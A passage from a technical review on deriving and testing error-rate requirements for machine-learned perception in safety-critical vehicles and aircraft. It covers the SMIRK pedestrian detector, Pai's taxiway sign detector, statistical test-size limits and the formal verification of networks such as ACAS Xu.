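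None of the targets follows from a decision about how often SMIRK may hit someone. A detector could meet the 7 per cent limit on misses while missing the same 7 per cent of pedestrians in every image, and the car would then fail to brake for 7 people in 100. If the misses were instead spread evenly over all pedestrians, the detector would still meet the limit, but the car would hardly ever fail to brake, because it gets another image a tenth of a second later. The limit on five-image sequences is meant, at least in part, to distinguish these two cases.

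### Why false positives are counted per image

Calculating a false alarm rate requires counting correct rejections, which is impossible for an object detector. Every part of an image with neither a pedestrian nor a box is a correct rejection, and an image contains an unlimited number of such parts. SMIRK's developers therefore divided the number of false positives by the number of images.

The measured false-positive rate depends heavily on which images are in the test set. In SMIRK's first test set, 97 per cent of the images contained a pedestrian. Within 80 metres, the detector produced 444 false positives in 105,588 images, or 0.42 per cent. But the published counts imply that about 430 of these came from the roughly 4,100 images with no pedestrian, or about one for every ten such images. If half of the test images had contained no pedestrian, the same detector's rate would have been about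 5 per cent.

It is also not always clear what counts as a false positive. The developers scored each predicted box by dividing the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two boxes cover. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as a detection and anything lower as a false positive. In one of their examples, the model drew a box around most of a pedestrian, but a single stray pixel below the arm had made the true box much larger. The score was 0.3, so the predicted box counted as a false positive, although Borg and colleagues point out that braking would have been the right response.

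*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) notes that a large error in a bounding box's position can register as both a false positive and a missed object. The error then counts against both halves of the "if and only if" requirement, even though the car may still do what it should.

### What the tests found

All of SMIRK's images came from a simulator. The developers kept the virtual car still and moved one object at a time past it, a pedestrian in 4,928 scenarios and a plain geometric shape in 100. They trained the model on three of the eight pedestrian figures, plus cylinders as examples of objects to ignore. They then tested it on two other figures, plus cones and spheres. Engineers who had not worked on the model separately verified it with the last three figures (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker), plus cubes and pyramids.

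The table compares the detector alone with the detector followed by the network that rejects out-of-distribution images.

| | Target | First test, detector alone | First test, with rejection | Verification, detector alone | Verification, with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Number of misses within 80 m | none set | 173 | 193 | 210 | 2,972 |
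| Misses within 50 m | 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss | 1% | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false positives in both tests. The developers had set its confidence threshold of 0.448 to meet that limit on images whose only non-human object was a cylinder. With cones and spheres, the same threshold let through four times as many false positives as the limit allows.

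In the first test, the rejection step removed every false positive caused by a shape. The 13 false positives that remained were misplaced boxes on real pedestrians. The step added only 20 misses among more than 100,000 pedestrian images. In the verification, however, misses within 80 metres rose fourteenfold. All 2,762 extra misses occurred within 50 metres, where there is least time to recover.

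Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but for the five-image sequences this depends on which version of the requirement applies. The written requirement allows up to 1 per cent of sequences to contain more than one miss, while the test tables allow up to 3 per cent. The verification result was 2.3 per cent, which meets only the 3 per cent limit.

The averages also combine figures that were missed at different rates. According to the published breakdown, 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses involved the male figure, and the only adult man in the verification data was the construction worker. If the three figures appeared about equally often within 50 metres, the complete component missed him in about 9 per cent of his images at that range, above the 7 per cent limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, on whom the detector alone performed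 worst, and the component met them.

The likely explanation is that the rejection network was trained on three figures in casual and business clothes, so work clothes differed from its training data. The effect could be worse in operation than 9 per cent suggests, because SMIRK never rechecks an object it has rejected.

The developers also ran the whole system in 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian. It braked at the first possible image every time and avoided a collision in 23 of them. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. Only four of the 25 drives involved the construction worker, which is too few to reveal a failure rate of 9 per cent. In 13 separate drives towards geometric shapes, the system never braked.

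SMIRK's low miss rates are also due in large part to its narrow operational design domain. Borg and colleagues warn that the simulator particularly limits the value of the negative examples, because its scenes contain only what has been scripted. Gauerhof and colleagues, by contrast, trained a pedestrian detector on videos of real streets. Its miss rate, averaged over a range of false-positive settings, was 29 per cent for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47 per cent for those between 50 and 75 pixels. The measures differ, but not by enough to explain the gap.

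### From a hazard to one image

Pai starts from an accepted rate of failure and works down to the model. The system watches for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and alerts the crew if they approach a restricted area. Because the pilots are also looking for the signs, safety engineers rated the loss or malfunction of the alert as minor, which allows it to happen once in 1,000 flight hours. The steps from there to the model are:

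- **Share of the limit.** Over a four-hour flight, the limit allows 4 failures in 1,000 flights. The engineers allotted a tenth of that, 4 in 10,000, to signs missed by the learned component.
- **Signs per flight.** They assumed that an aircraft meets two signs per flight and halved the figure, to 2 in 10,000. Pai applies this to each taxi operation with a sign.
- **Time to decide.** The camera must find a sign from at most 85 metres away. At 30 knots, a pilot who takes three seconds to react travels 46 metres before braking, and stopping takes another 20. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, and the system examines 12 images in that time.
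- **Confirmation.** The software reports a sign if the model detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore fails when the model misses the sign in 7 or more.

Let p be the chance that the model misses the sign in one image. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of exactly i misses is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12, multiplied by the chance of any one such pattern. Adding up the cases that cause a failure gives

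P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

With p = 0.1, the term for seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 in 100,000. The remaining terms bring the total to 5.0 in 100,000, a quarter of the limit of 2 in 10,000. The model could miss the sign in 12.4 per cent of images before the total reached that limit, but Pai sets the requirement at 10 per cent.

Confirmation over several images thus appears to turn a model that misses one sign image in ten into a component that misses one sign in 20,000.

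The answer is sensitive to details of the calculation. In an earlier assessment of the same system, Dmitriev and colleagues (2024) used a different probability distribution and allowed a miss rate of 19 per cent per image, with a sign confirmed after five detections. By the formula above, a system with those values would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice Pai's limit.

### When misses come together

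The formula treats the 12 images as independent, but misses come in runs, just as false detections do. If the sign is dirty or the sun is behind it, the model may miss it in all 12.

In the extreme case, misses are perfectly correlated, so the model detects a given sign either in every image or in none. With a per-image miss rate of 0.1, it misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit, and confirmation does not help. To meet the limit, the model would need a per-image miss rate of 2 in 10,000.

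A much weaker correlation is enough to invalidate the result. Suppose the model always misses 1 per cent of signs and misses the others independently from image to image, with an average miss rate that is still 10 per cent per image. It meets Pai's per-image requirement exactly but overlooks slightly more than 1 sign in 100, about 50 times the limit. If the model always misses even one sign in 5,000, those misses alone reach the limit.

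Misses were strongly correlated in SMIRK's first test. The detector missed about 0.17 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres. If the misses had been independent, about 3 of the 101,564 five-image sequences would have contained more than one, but 216 did. Most of the misses had a common cause, since 169 of the 191 at all distances came from 778 images in which the edge of the picture cut off part of the pedestrian. Someone walking into view stays at the edge for several images in a row, so several misses can fall in the same sequence.

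*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle and varied how often, and for how long, the car failed to detect it. The longest gap in detection had a much greater effect on whether the cars collided than the share of images in which the vehicle was detected. If the gaps were short enough, the car could avoid a collision even when it detected the vehicle ahead only occasionally.

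Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated, which violates the formula's assumption, but gives two reasons for using it anyway. First, the formula serves only to write the requirements. Engineers must check the finished component on real, correlated image sequences and may not use the formula to prove that it passes. Second, random misses lie between the best case, a model that is always right, and the worst, a model that is consistently wrong. Pai concludes that the targets are the minimum required and calls them the tolerable worst case.

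The first ground is sound, but it changes the purpose of the 10 per cent figure. Pai keeps the original limit of 2 in 10,000 missed signs as a separate requirement. If engineers test the component against that limit on whole approaches to signs, correlation can't distort the result, although they will need a great many approaches. The per-image target is then a rough design goal for developers, and meeting it is not evidence that the component is safe.

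The second reason is weaker, because if random misses lie between the best and worst cases, a target derived from them does not protect against anything worse. The model that always misses 1 per cent of signs meets the per-image target but still breaks the limit from which the target was derived.

### False alerts in the same system

Pai's limit of 2 in 10,000 applies to any malfunction of sign detection, including alerts for signs that aren't there. But Pai assumes the scene contains nothing the model could mistake for a "No Entry" sign, so the whole allowance goes to missed signs. Pai plans to add false positives in later work and says the present requirements are too optimistic without them.

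The same formula gives a rough estimate of what false detections would add. An aircraft that taxis for 15 minutes with no sign in view produces 750 separate windows of 12 images. If false detections are independent and the model wrongly detects a sign in 10 per cent of images, the rate Pai allows for misses, the crew get at least one false alert on about one taxi run in three. The two results differ so much because the system can miss a sign only during a window of about one second, but can falsely detect one at any time in the 15 minutes.

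With a false rate of 5 per cent, the choice of confirmation threshold has these effects:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Missed signs (10% of images missed) | Taxi runs with a false alert (5% of images falsely detected) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 13% |
| 6 | 5 in 100,000 | 0.8% |
| 7 | 5 in 10,000 | 0.04% |

None of these settings keeps both errors under 2 in 10,000. Requiring more detections works much like raising the confidence threshold. At Pai's setting of six detections, missed signs use a quarter of the allowance. For false alerts to fit within the rest, the model could falsely detect a sign in at most about 2.5 per cent of images.

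Correlated errors also make false alerts more likely. If something beside the taxiway looks like a "No Entry" sign to the model, it will probably look like one in most of the 12 images, so requiring six detections doesn't filter it out. Because the network is frozen, the same object could trigger an alert whenever an aircraft passes it in similar light.

### Starting from the crash rate

Other researchers begin with crashes and ask which perception errors could cause them. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, take the rate of serious crashes on German motorways, about one in 130,000 hours of driving, and aim for a self-driving car that does roughly ten times better. Their basic formula is

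crash rate = rate of perception errors × share of time in which such an error would cause a crash

They add one such product for missed objects to another for false alarms. From drone recordings of motorway traffic, they estimate that a car spends about 20 per cent of its time in situations where missing a vehicle would matter. To have no more than one serious crash in a million hours, the car may therefore make at most one serious miss in about 200,000 hours.

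Unlike SMIRK's 7 per cent, this target follows from an explicit decision about acceptable harm. One weakness is that multiplying the two numbers assumes errors are no more likely in dangerous situations than in safe ones. Spray from a lorry just ahead could easily make that assumption false.

Oboril and colleagues also treat each image as a new situation. When they tried their method on a research detector, they found three serious misses, lasting 17 images in total, in 1.4 hours of recordings. They counted every image as a separate error and calculated one serious crash every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss once would give one serious crash every 2.3 hours. They recognise the problem and plan to include the duration of errors in a later version.

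The worked example leaves out false alarms. In the motorway data, a false alarm would have serious consequences only if it lasted more than a second and caused sustained emergency braking while a vehicle travelling at 130 km/h was less than 20 metres behind. This reasoning holds only for traffic like that in the recordings.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, deal with correlation more directly. They divide the acceptable chance of a crash caused by perception among particular dangers, such as turning left in front of an oncoming car that the system has misjudged. For each danger, they work out which sequences of errors would lead to a crash, then divide the cases again by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or a shiny car body.

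They convert the limit on sequences into a limit on single images only at this point, and the conversion depends on the condition. Errors caused by raindrops can be treated as independent from one image to the next, but errors caused by a reflective surface can't, because the surface is still there in the next image. Applying this to Pai's signs would mean using the binomial formula in rain and a much stricter per-image limit for signs with a lasting defect. The engineers would need to know in advance which conditions matter and how common each one is.

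*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the method to a car approaching a stationary vehicle. The tracking software stops tracking a vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and a physical calculation shows that five more lead to a crash, so the dangerous event is a run of 14 misses. If the miss rate were 10 per cent and images were independent, the chance of missing the vehicle in any given 14 images would be one in 100 trillion. That figure is not credible, for the reasons above, but engineers can check the requirement "no runs of 14" directly on recorded drives. The study considers only missed vehicles.

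### Changing the requirement after a failure

All these methods assume that the engineers know what to require at the start. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, instead search a simulator for situations where a braking system fails, and use the failures to revise the model, the system around it or the requirement. Their system, which used the same family of detector as SMIRK, at first consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake.

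A larger model with adjusted thresholds missed fewer children but braked unnecessarily more often. In normal weather, further training on 1,000 examples of child pedestrians eliminated collisions in the scenarios that had previously failed. A separate change made the system brake gently at 30 per cent confidence and fully only above 85 per cent, which reduced collisions with children from every run to 2 runs in 25.

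Bennaceur and colleagues then rewrote the requirement to limit the visibility conditions in which the system has to work, set thresholds for confidence and processing time, and require a graded response when the system is uncertain. The new version is easier to satisfy than "brake if and only if", partly because it permits gentle braking for something that may turn out not to be a pedestrian.

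## How much testing shows that errors are rare enough?

Engineers test for the two errors separately because a system can miss an activation only when one is needed but can activate falsely at any time. They measure missed activations as a share of demands (situations that require activation) and false activations per hour or per kilometre.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) say that a probability of failure on demand suits systems that act only in emergencies, such as a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, while a failure rate over time suits systems that actively control a dangerous process. Emergency braking needs both measures, the first for missed activations and the second for false ones.

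A single error rate for all decisions would almost completely hide the misses. If one decision in 360 million involves a danger, as in the earlier example, a system that never brakes is wrong only about three times in a billion decisions.

### What a test without errors shows

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without an error. If its true chance of error in each trial is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers usually rule out any value of p that would make a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

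(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 demands without a miss. The same reasoning applies to false activations over time. If they occur at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), so after T hours without one, the upper limit on λ is about 3 / T. Showing fewer than one false activation in 10 million hours takes about 30 million hours without one. A hundred test cars driving day and night would need 34 years to cover that many hours.

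The 95 per cent is how often the test would catch a system at the limit. It isn't the probability that this system is good enough, which also depends on what engineers knew beforehand.

A good system can also fail the test. One that misses 1 demand in 10,000, a tenth of the permitted rate, still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one miss in 3,000 demands. Engineers can plan a test that allows some misses, but it must be longer, with about 4,700 demands if one miss is allowed and 6,300 if two are.

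By this measure, SMIRK's simulated drives provide little evidence that its errors are rare. SMIRK braked at the first possible image in all 25 drives towards a pedestrian, which gives an upper limit of 11 per cent on its miss rate. The 13 drives towards geometric shapes give an upper limit of 21 per cent on false activations per approach. Both limits assume that the drives were a fair sample of real use.

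If an emergency occurs once every 10,000 hours, encountering 3,000 natural demands would also take 30 million hours of driving. But engineers can stage demands on a test track or in a simulator much more easily than they can stage ordinary driving.

### The classic limits

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so seeing a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They used "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one per 10 million hours, so the false-activation target above is right at the edge of that range.

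Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. On their model, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 without one, but only about one chance in 1,000 of another million. Still, they didn't regard extreme targets as absurd, because a rate of one failure in a billion hours means about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

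Daniels and Tudor point out that IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its top integrity level but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The best-known figures for self-driving cars come from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). It uses the crash rates of human drivers in the US to calculate how many miles a self-driving fleet would need to drive to provide three kinds of evidence.

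| Evidence wanted, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No events, to show a rate no worse than the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| An estimate within 20% of the true rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| An 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement on humans | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

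The top row is the same calculation as before, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. The mileage in the second row is much higher because the fleet must accumulate about 96 deaths before the estimate is precise enough.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving constantly at 25 mph, which would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A fleet of 10,000 would take about six and a half weeks, but developers would have to put all those cars on the road before they had evidence that the cars were safe.

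These mileages concern crashes involving a whole vehicle. Most false activations cause no crash, as the Tesla investigation showed, so engineers can measure them with less driving.

### Starting from what engineers already know

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) object that earlier calculations left out everything known about a car before it went on the road. In the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor who worked on the same problem argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first. On this view, the useful question is how much test driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify.

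A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. Few engineers could justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial one, such as "we are 90 per cent confident that the system misses at most 1 demand in 10,000". It then uses whichever complete prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable conclusion.

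Let a be the prior confidence that the failure rate meets an engineering target t, and let b be the looser limit that the assessor needs to establish. After n trials without a failure, the results in Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give a minimum confidence in b of

a(1 − t)ⁿ / [a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

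The most pessimistic assessor assumes that a good system only just meets t, so it is as unlikely as possible to complete a test without errors. This assessor also assumes that a bad system is only just worse than b, so it is as likely as possible to complete the test without errors.

With a = 0.9, t = 1 in 10,000 and b = 1 in 1,000, about 830 clean demands raise the confidence to 95 per cent, compared with 3,000 in the earlier calculation. For false activations, with a target ten times stricter than the limit, the requirement falls from 30 million hours to about 8.3 million.

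Most of that saving comes from the prior. If the engineers start 50 per cent confident, they need about 3,300 demands, and if they start 95 per cent confident, they need none. So they have to justify their starting confidence, which can be as hard as the original problem.

Past success can justify only limited confidence in the next project. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successful projects, someone with no other information should put the next one's chance of success at (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, that is about 92 per cent, provided the projects were similar and someone had established that all ten met their targets.

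Developers also can't argue that a learned component may contain no faults at all, as they can for some ordinary software. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) consider the absence of faults implausible for machine learning because its failures are too easy to find.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice, even with this method. The method lets engineers use partial knowledge without filling the gaps with invented assumptions, which could make the result dangerously optimistic. It doesn't protect them if what they claim to know is wrong.

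### Simulating more than anyone could drive

Running tests on a computer much faster than real time might make millions of hours of testing practical, but Butler and Finelli found that this depends on how often the system receives an input. They assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second and kept the limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system with ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, while one with one input a month would need 16 days.

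They doubted that this would help with real-time systems such as flight controls, which can't reduce their input rate. They added that systems with fewer inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that someone also has to check whether each answer is correct.

Emergency braking may be easier to test sufficiently than flight control, because SMIRK's network processes an image only when radar predicts a collision. Suppose this happens once an hour and a simulator needs one second to reproduce each case. Simulating the 30 million cases from 30 million hours of driving would then take about 350 days on one computer, or one day on 350 computers. The simulation also specifies whether a pedestrian is present, so nobody has to judge the network's answers. The main difficulty is making the simulated cases resemble what cars would encounter on real roads.

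Rare-event simulation reduces the number of test cases needed by making the difficult ones more common. Suppose pedestrians in heavy spray make up 1 demand in 1,000, and the system misses a tenth of them. A random sample of 10,000 demands would contain about ten such pedestrians and one miss. If engineers instead make half of the sample spray cases, they will see about 500 misses. Spray cases are 500 times too common in this sample, so the engineers count each miss as 1/500 of a miss. With this method, called importance sampling, the estimate is still 1 in 10,000, but it is based on 500 observed misses instead of one.

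The correction works only if engineers know how common spray is in real use and the simulated spray affects the detector as real spray does. A simulator that contains no low sun will never reveal a failure caused by low sun, however the engineers weight the sample.

### Replaying drives and running silently

Engineers can avoid some of these assumptions by running the new software on recordings of real drives. This works well for measuring false activations, because almost any activation during uneventful driving is false. But once the software commands braking, the rest of the recording no longer matches what the car would have seen. The recording car's sensor setup must also be similar to the new car's, because a camera mounted at a different height takes different pictures.

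Missed activations are harder to find this way because human drivers prevent most collisions. Someone has to decide whether a crash would have followed if the driver had done nothing. Salako and Muhammad describe two ways to decide on the correct response. If nobody's intervention changed the outcome, the later data show whether the danger was real. Otherwise, engineers must reconstruct what would have happened, including how other road users might have reacted. The result depends on their model and may not be definitive.

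In one US field trial, the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, vehicles recorded sensor data ten times a second along with video. Analysts could then distinguish valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and cases where the system correctly gave no alert.

A carmaker can collect far more hours of driving by running the function in customers' vehicles in shadow mode, where it records when it would have braked but can't operate the brakes. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would accumulate 30 million hours in 30 days.

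Silent running detects false activations much better than missed ones. If the function would have braked hard and the driver carried on safely without slowing or swerving, the activation was almost certainly false. When the function misses a danger, there is no activation to record, so the car needs another trigger for saving data, such as a crash or hard braking by the driver. These triggers will miss cases in which the driver avoided the danger by steering gently. The method also relies on the silent version having the same sensors and software as the version that will control the brakes, and being driven on the same kinds of roads.

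### When the log doesn't say which error occurred

In a study published in August 2026, Salako and Muhammad examine what happens when such records are incomplete. An assessor may know that a system failed once without knowing whether it acted needlessly or missed a danger. The study is mathematical and uses no data from real cars. Its example is a monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned movements and either allows each one or intervenes.

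The assessor starts 90 per cent confident that the monitor makes at most about one error in 9 billion decisions, and wants 95 per cent confidence in some looser limit. Salako and Muhammad derived the least favourable conclusion both with and without knowledge of the error type. If no failure occurs, the type makes no difference, so every version of the derivation requires the same number of correct decisions.

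After a single failure, the amount of further testing needed depends on whether the assessor knows the type of error. In one case, the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred can regain 95 per cent confidence after roughly 10 billion more correct decisions, while one who also knows the type of error needs about 10 trillion. The second figure assumes that each type of error has some minimum probability, however small. Without that assumption, the informed assessor's confidence falls to zero, and further correct decisions cannot restore it.

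Not knowing whether a monitor's errors were missed dangers or false activations can make the monitor look better. This happens because a conservative method must allow for the possibility that a good monitor makes errors of only one type. If a good monitor could only miss dangers, a single false activation would prove that this monitor isn't good, but an assessor who doesn't know the error's type can't draw that conclusion. To avoid this, Salako and Muhammad calculate the confidence for every possible combination of error types and use the lowest.

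The very large numbers come from deliberately extreme priors, and the targets are only illustrative, so a carmaker can't use them to decide how far to drive. But they are a strong reason to record the type of every failure, which takes much less work than testing trillions of extra decisions.

Salako and Muhammad also tested the assumption that successive decisions are independent. When they allowed some doubt about it, a longer run of correct decisions at first raised the minimum confidence but eventually lowered it towards zero. A very long run without errors may mean that conditions stayed easy, in which case even a poor monitor could have made no errors.

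### Pai's 26,393 images

The rule of three is no use for checking a model on single images when the requirement already accepts many errors. Pai allows the "No Entry" sign detector to miss the sign in 10 per cent of images, so the question is how closely a measured miss rate matches the true one. Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer for n independent samples:

P(measured and true rates differ by more than ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

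Setting the right-hand side to an acceptable probability δ and rearranging gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai chooses δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.012. The tolerance, ε, is half the gap between the 10 per cent miss rate allowed in testing and the 12.4 per cent at which the calculated number of missed signs would reach its limit. These values require 26,393 test images. If a model misses the sign in 10 per cent of them, its true miss rate is at most 11.2 per cent, unless the sample is unrepresentative, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening.

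Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution, so it usually requires more samples than necessary. Pai suggests using the normal approximation instead, which would require about 6,800 images at a miss rate near 10 per cent. The excess is especially large for rare errors. Under Hoeffding's inequality, measuring a rate of 2 missed signs in 10,000 to within 1 in 10,000 would take 380 million approaches, whereas 15,000 approaches without a miss would be enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 2 in 10,000.

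Both calculations require independent samples, but successive video images are not independent. At ten images a second, 26,393 images are 44 minutes of video, or about 2,200 approaches to a sign. If the model tends to detect or miss a sign throughout an approach, the effective number of samples is closer to 2,200 than 26,393. The tolerance then grows from 1.2 to about 4.2 percentage points, so the true miss rate could be 14 per cent when the measured rate is 10 per cent. To be safe, engineers would need 26,393 separate approaches, or about 13,000 flights at Pai's two signs per flight. Even these approaches wouldn't be fully independent if the aircraft kept returning to the same airports.

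The samples must also come from the conditions of actual use. Suppose the model misses half of the signs in low sun and 7.9 per cent of the rest. If low sun affects 5 per cent of the test images, the average miss rate is 10 per cent and the model passes. At an airport where low sun affects 20 per cent of images, the rate rises to 16 per cent. Collecting more test images in the original proportions would make the 10 per cent estimate more precise, but it would still be too low for that airport.

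### Rare conditions inside a good average

An overall limit on the miss rate is a poor guide to the rate in uncommon conditions. If 1 per cent of 3,000 demands involve a pedestrian at night in rain, the test contains 30 such cases. A system that misses one in 20 of these pedestrians has a 21 per cent chance of detecting all 30. Even if it does, the upper limit on the miss rate for that condition is about 10 per cent, 100 times the overall limit of 1 in 1,000.

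Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 in each of 20 conditions would take 60,000 demands. Conditions also combine, and ten characteristics with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations. Testers can instead cover only the 405 possible pairs of values from two different characteristics, but they may then miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, suggest looking for cases that the model handles badly. They measure how well a test set covers known conditions, add data to fill the gaps, and keep the additions that lower measured performance. They tried this on a stop-sign detector and a model that finds railway tracks in images. Performance fell on both enlarged test sets, which suggests that some weaknesses had gone undetected with the original sets.

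A test set built this way doesn't give the failure rate for ordinary use, because difficult cases are more common in it than in ordinary use. Engineers can correct for this by weighting the cases, as in rare-event simulation, if they know how often each one occurs in ordinary use. Otherwise they need two test sets, one to find weaknesses and one to represent ordinary use.

### Why harmless situations are hard to sample

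Engineers can describe a demand and then create it, for example by moving a dummy into a car's path at different speeds. They can't describe the absence of danger in the same way because it includes every shadow, reflection, bridge, poster and plastic bag that a car may meet. If engineers could list the harmless things that cause false braking, they would probably have trained the model on them already.

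SMIRK's cones and spheres exposed false detections that its cylinders had not, but tests with these shapes give little indication of how the detector would respond to a bus shelter. A staged test measures how often the system brakes for chosen objects, not how often it brakes in an ordinary hour of driving.

Long exposure to normal roads therefore remains the main evidence for a low rate of false activations. But hours of driving aren't necessarily independent samples. A frozen network that doesn't activate for a bridge on Monday probably won't on Tuesday in similar light, so a commuter's second trip adds less evidence than the first. The 30 million hours collected in one month by a million cars would contain many repeated journeys and only one season. Spreading the same hours over a year and more varied routes would give better evidence, though there is no simple formula for how much better.

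Littlewood and Strigini, writing about ordinary software, knew of no way to use failure data from one environment to predict reliability in another. A braking system's clean record in California may likewise be little help in predicting its reliability in Norway in winter.

### What survives when the model changes

Salako and Muhammad count both further training and a changed decision threshold as significant software updates, and their results hold only between such updates. This limits how much evidence a developer can accumulate, since no version of a model that changes every month can be tested for a year.

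Littlewood and Strigini noted that repairing a program can introduce a new fault and that there is no upper limit on how much harm this might do. The only way they saw to gain high confidence in the repaired program was to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. A reviewer can at least see which lines of ordinary code have changed, but retraining a network can alter all of its millions of parameters, so fixing its response to construction workers might spoil its response to children.

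Engineers can reuse the old recordings, simulated scenarios and labels by running the new model on them, but the old error counts do not automatically carry over. This is a particular problem for silent running, because engineers can't tell from a log of only the old model's decisions what the new model would have done with the same images.

A change to the threshold alone requires less new testing. If a detector simply compares a score with a threshold, raising the threshold can remove detections but never add any. The earlier evidence that false activations are rare still holds, and only missed activations need new tests. Lowering the threshold reverses this. If the log contains the scores, engineers can recalculate both error rates without driving again.

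Salako and Muhammad also cite methods for reusing evidence after larger changes. These methods assume that the new version improves on the old one, or start from some prior confidence that the software has no faults. Improvement is a plausible assumption for a small change with good comparison tests, but it needs its own evidence, because retraining may improve average performance while making performance worse in some rare condition.

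Repeatedly fixing faults also brings smaller and smaller gains. In data that Littlewood and Strigini present from a command and control system, total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and the remaining ones take longer to find and contribute less to the failure rate.

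Each reuse of a test set also weakens it. If engineers compare 100 models on the same images and choose the best, that model is more likely to have scored well by luck than if they had tested only one. Applying Pai's formula to all 100 at once raises the requirement from 26,393 images to about 42,400. This is enough only if the engineers fixed all 100 models before seeing any results. If they use each result to decide how to train the next model, the test set gradually becomes part of the training, and they need fresh images for the final test.

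## Can proof or calibrated confidence supply the guarantee that testing cannot?

A test gives direct evidence only about the inputs engineers tried. Formal verification uses mathematics to check every input in a stated region. Conformal prediction takes a sample, as testing does, and uses it to choose a confidence threshold that keeps the average miss rate below a target. Both methods rest on theorems whose conditions a camera on a public road doesn't always meet.

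### Searching for a counterexample

To verify a network, an engineer specifies a region of inputs and an output that must not occur there. A program called a verifier then searches the region for an input that produces the forbidden output. Any such input is a counterexample, which refutes the property. If the verifier shows that none exists, it has proved the property for every input in the region.

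This is possible because a network is a long formula made of simple steps. In many networks, each node adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a toy network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose that y must never reach 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a quick bound gives y ≤ 2, which is too loose to prove the property. But the verifier can split the region at x = 0. The second term is zero when x ≥ 0 and the first is zero when x < 0, so y ≤ 1 in both cases, and two short calculations prove the property for infinitely many inputs.

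Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could in theory have 2³⁰⁰ cases to check. Verifiers avoid most of these by tightening the bounds enough to show that many ReLUs can't switch within the region.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers stored the advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It outputs scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right.

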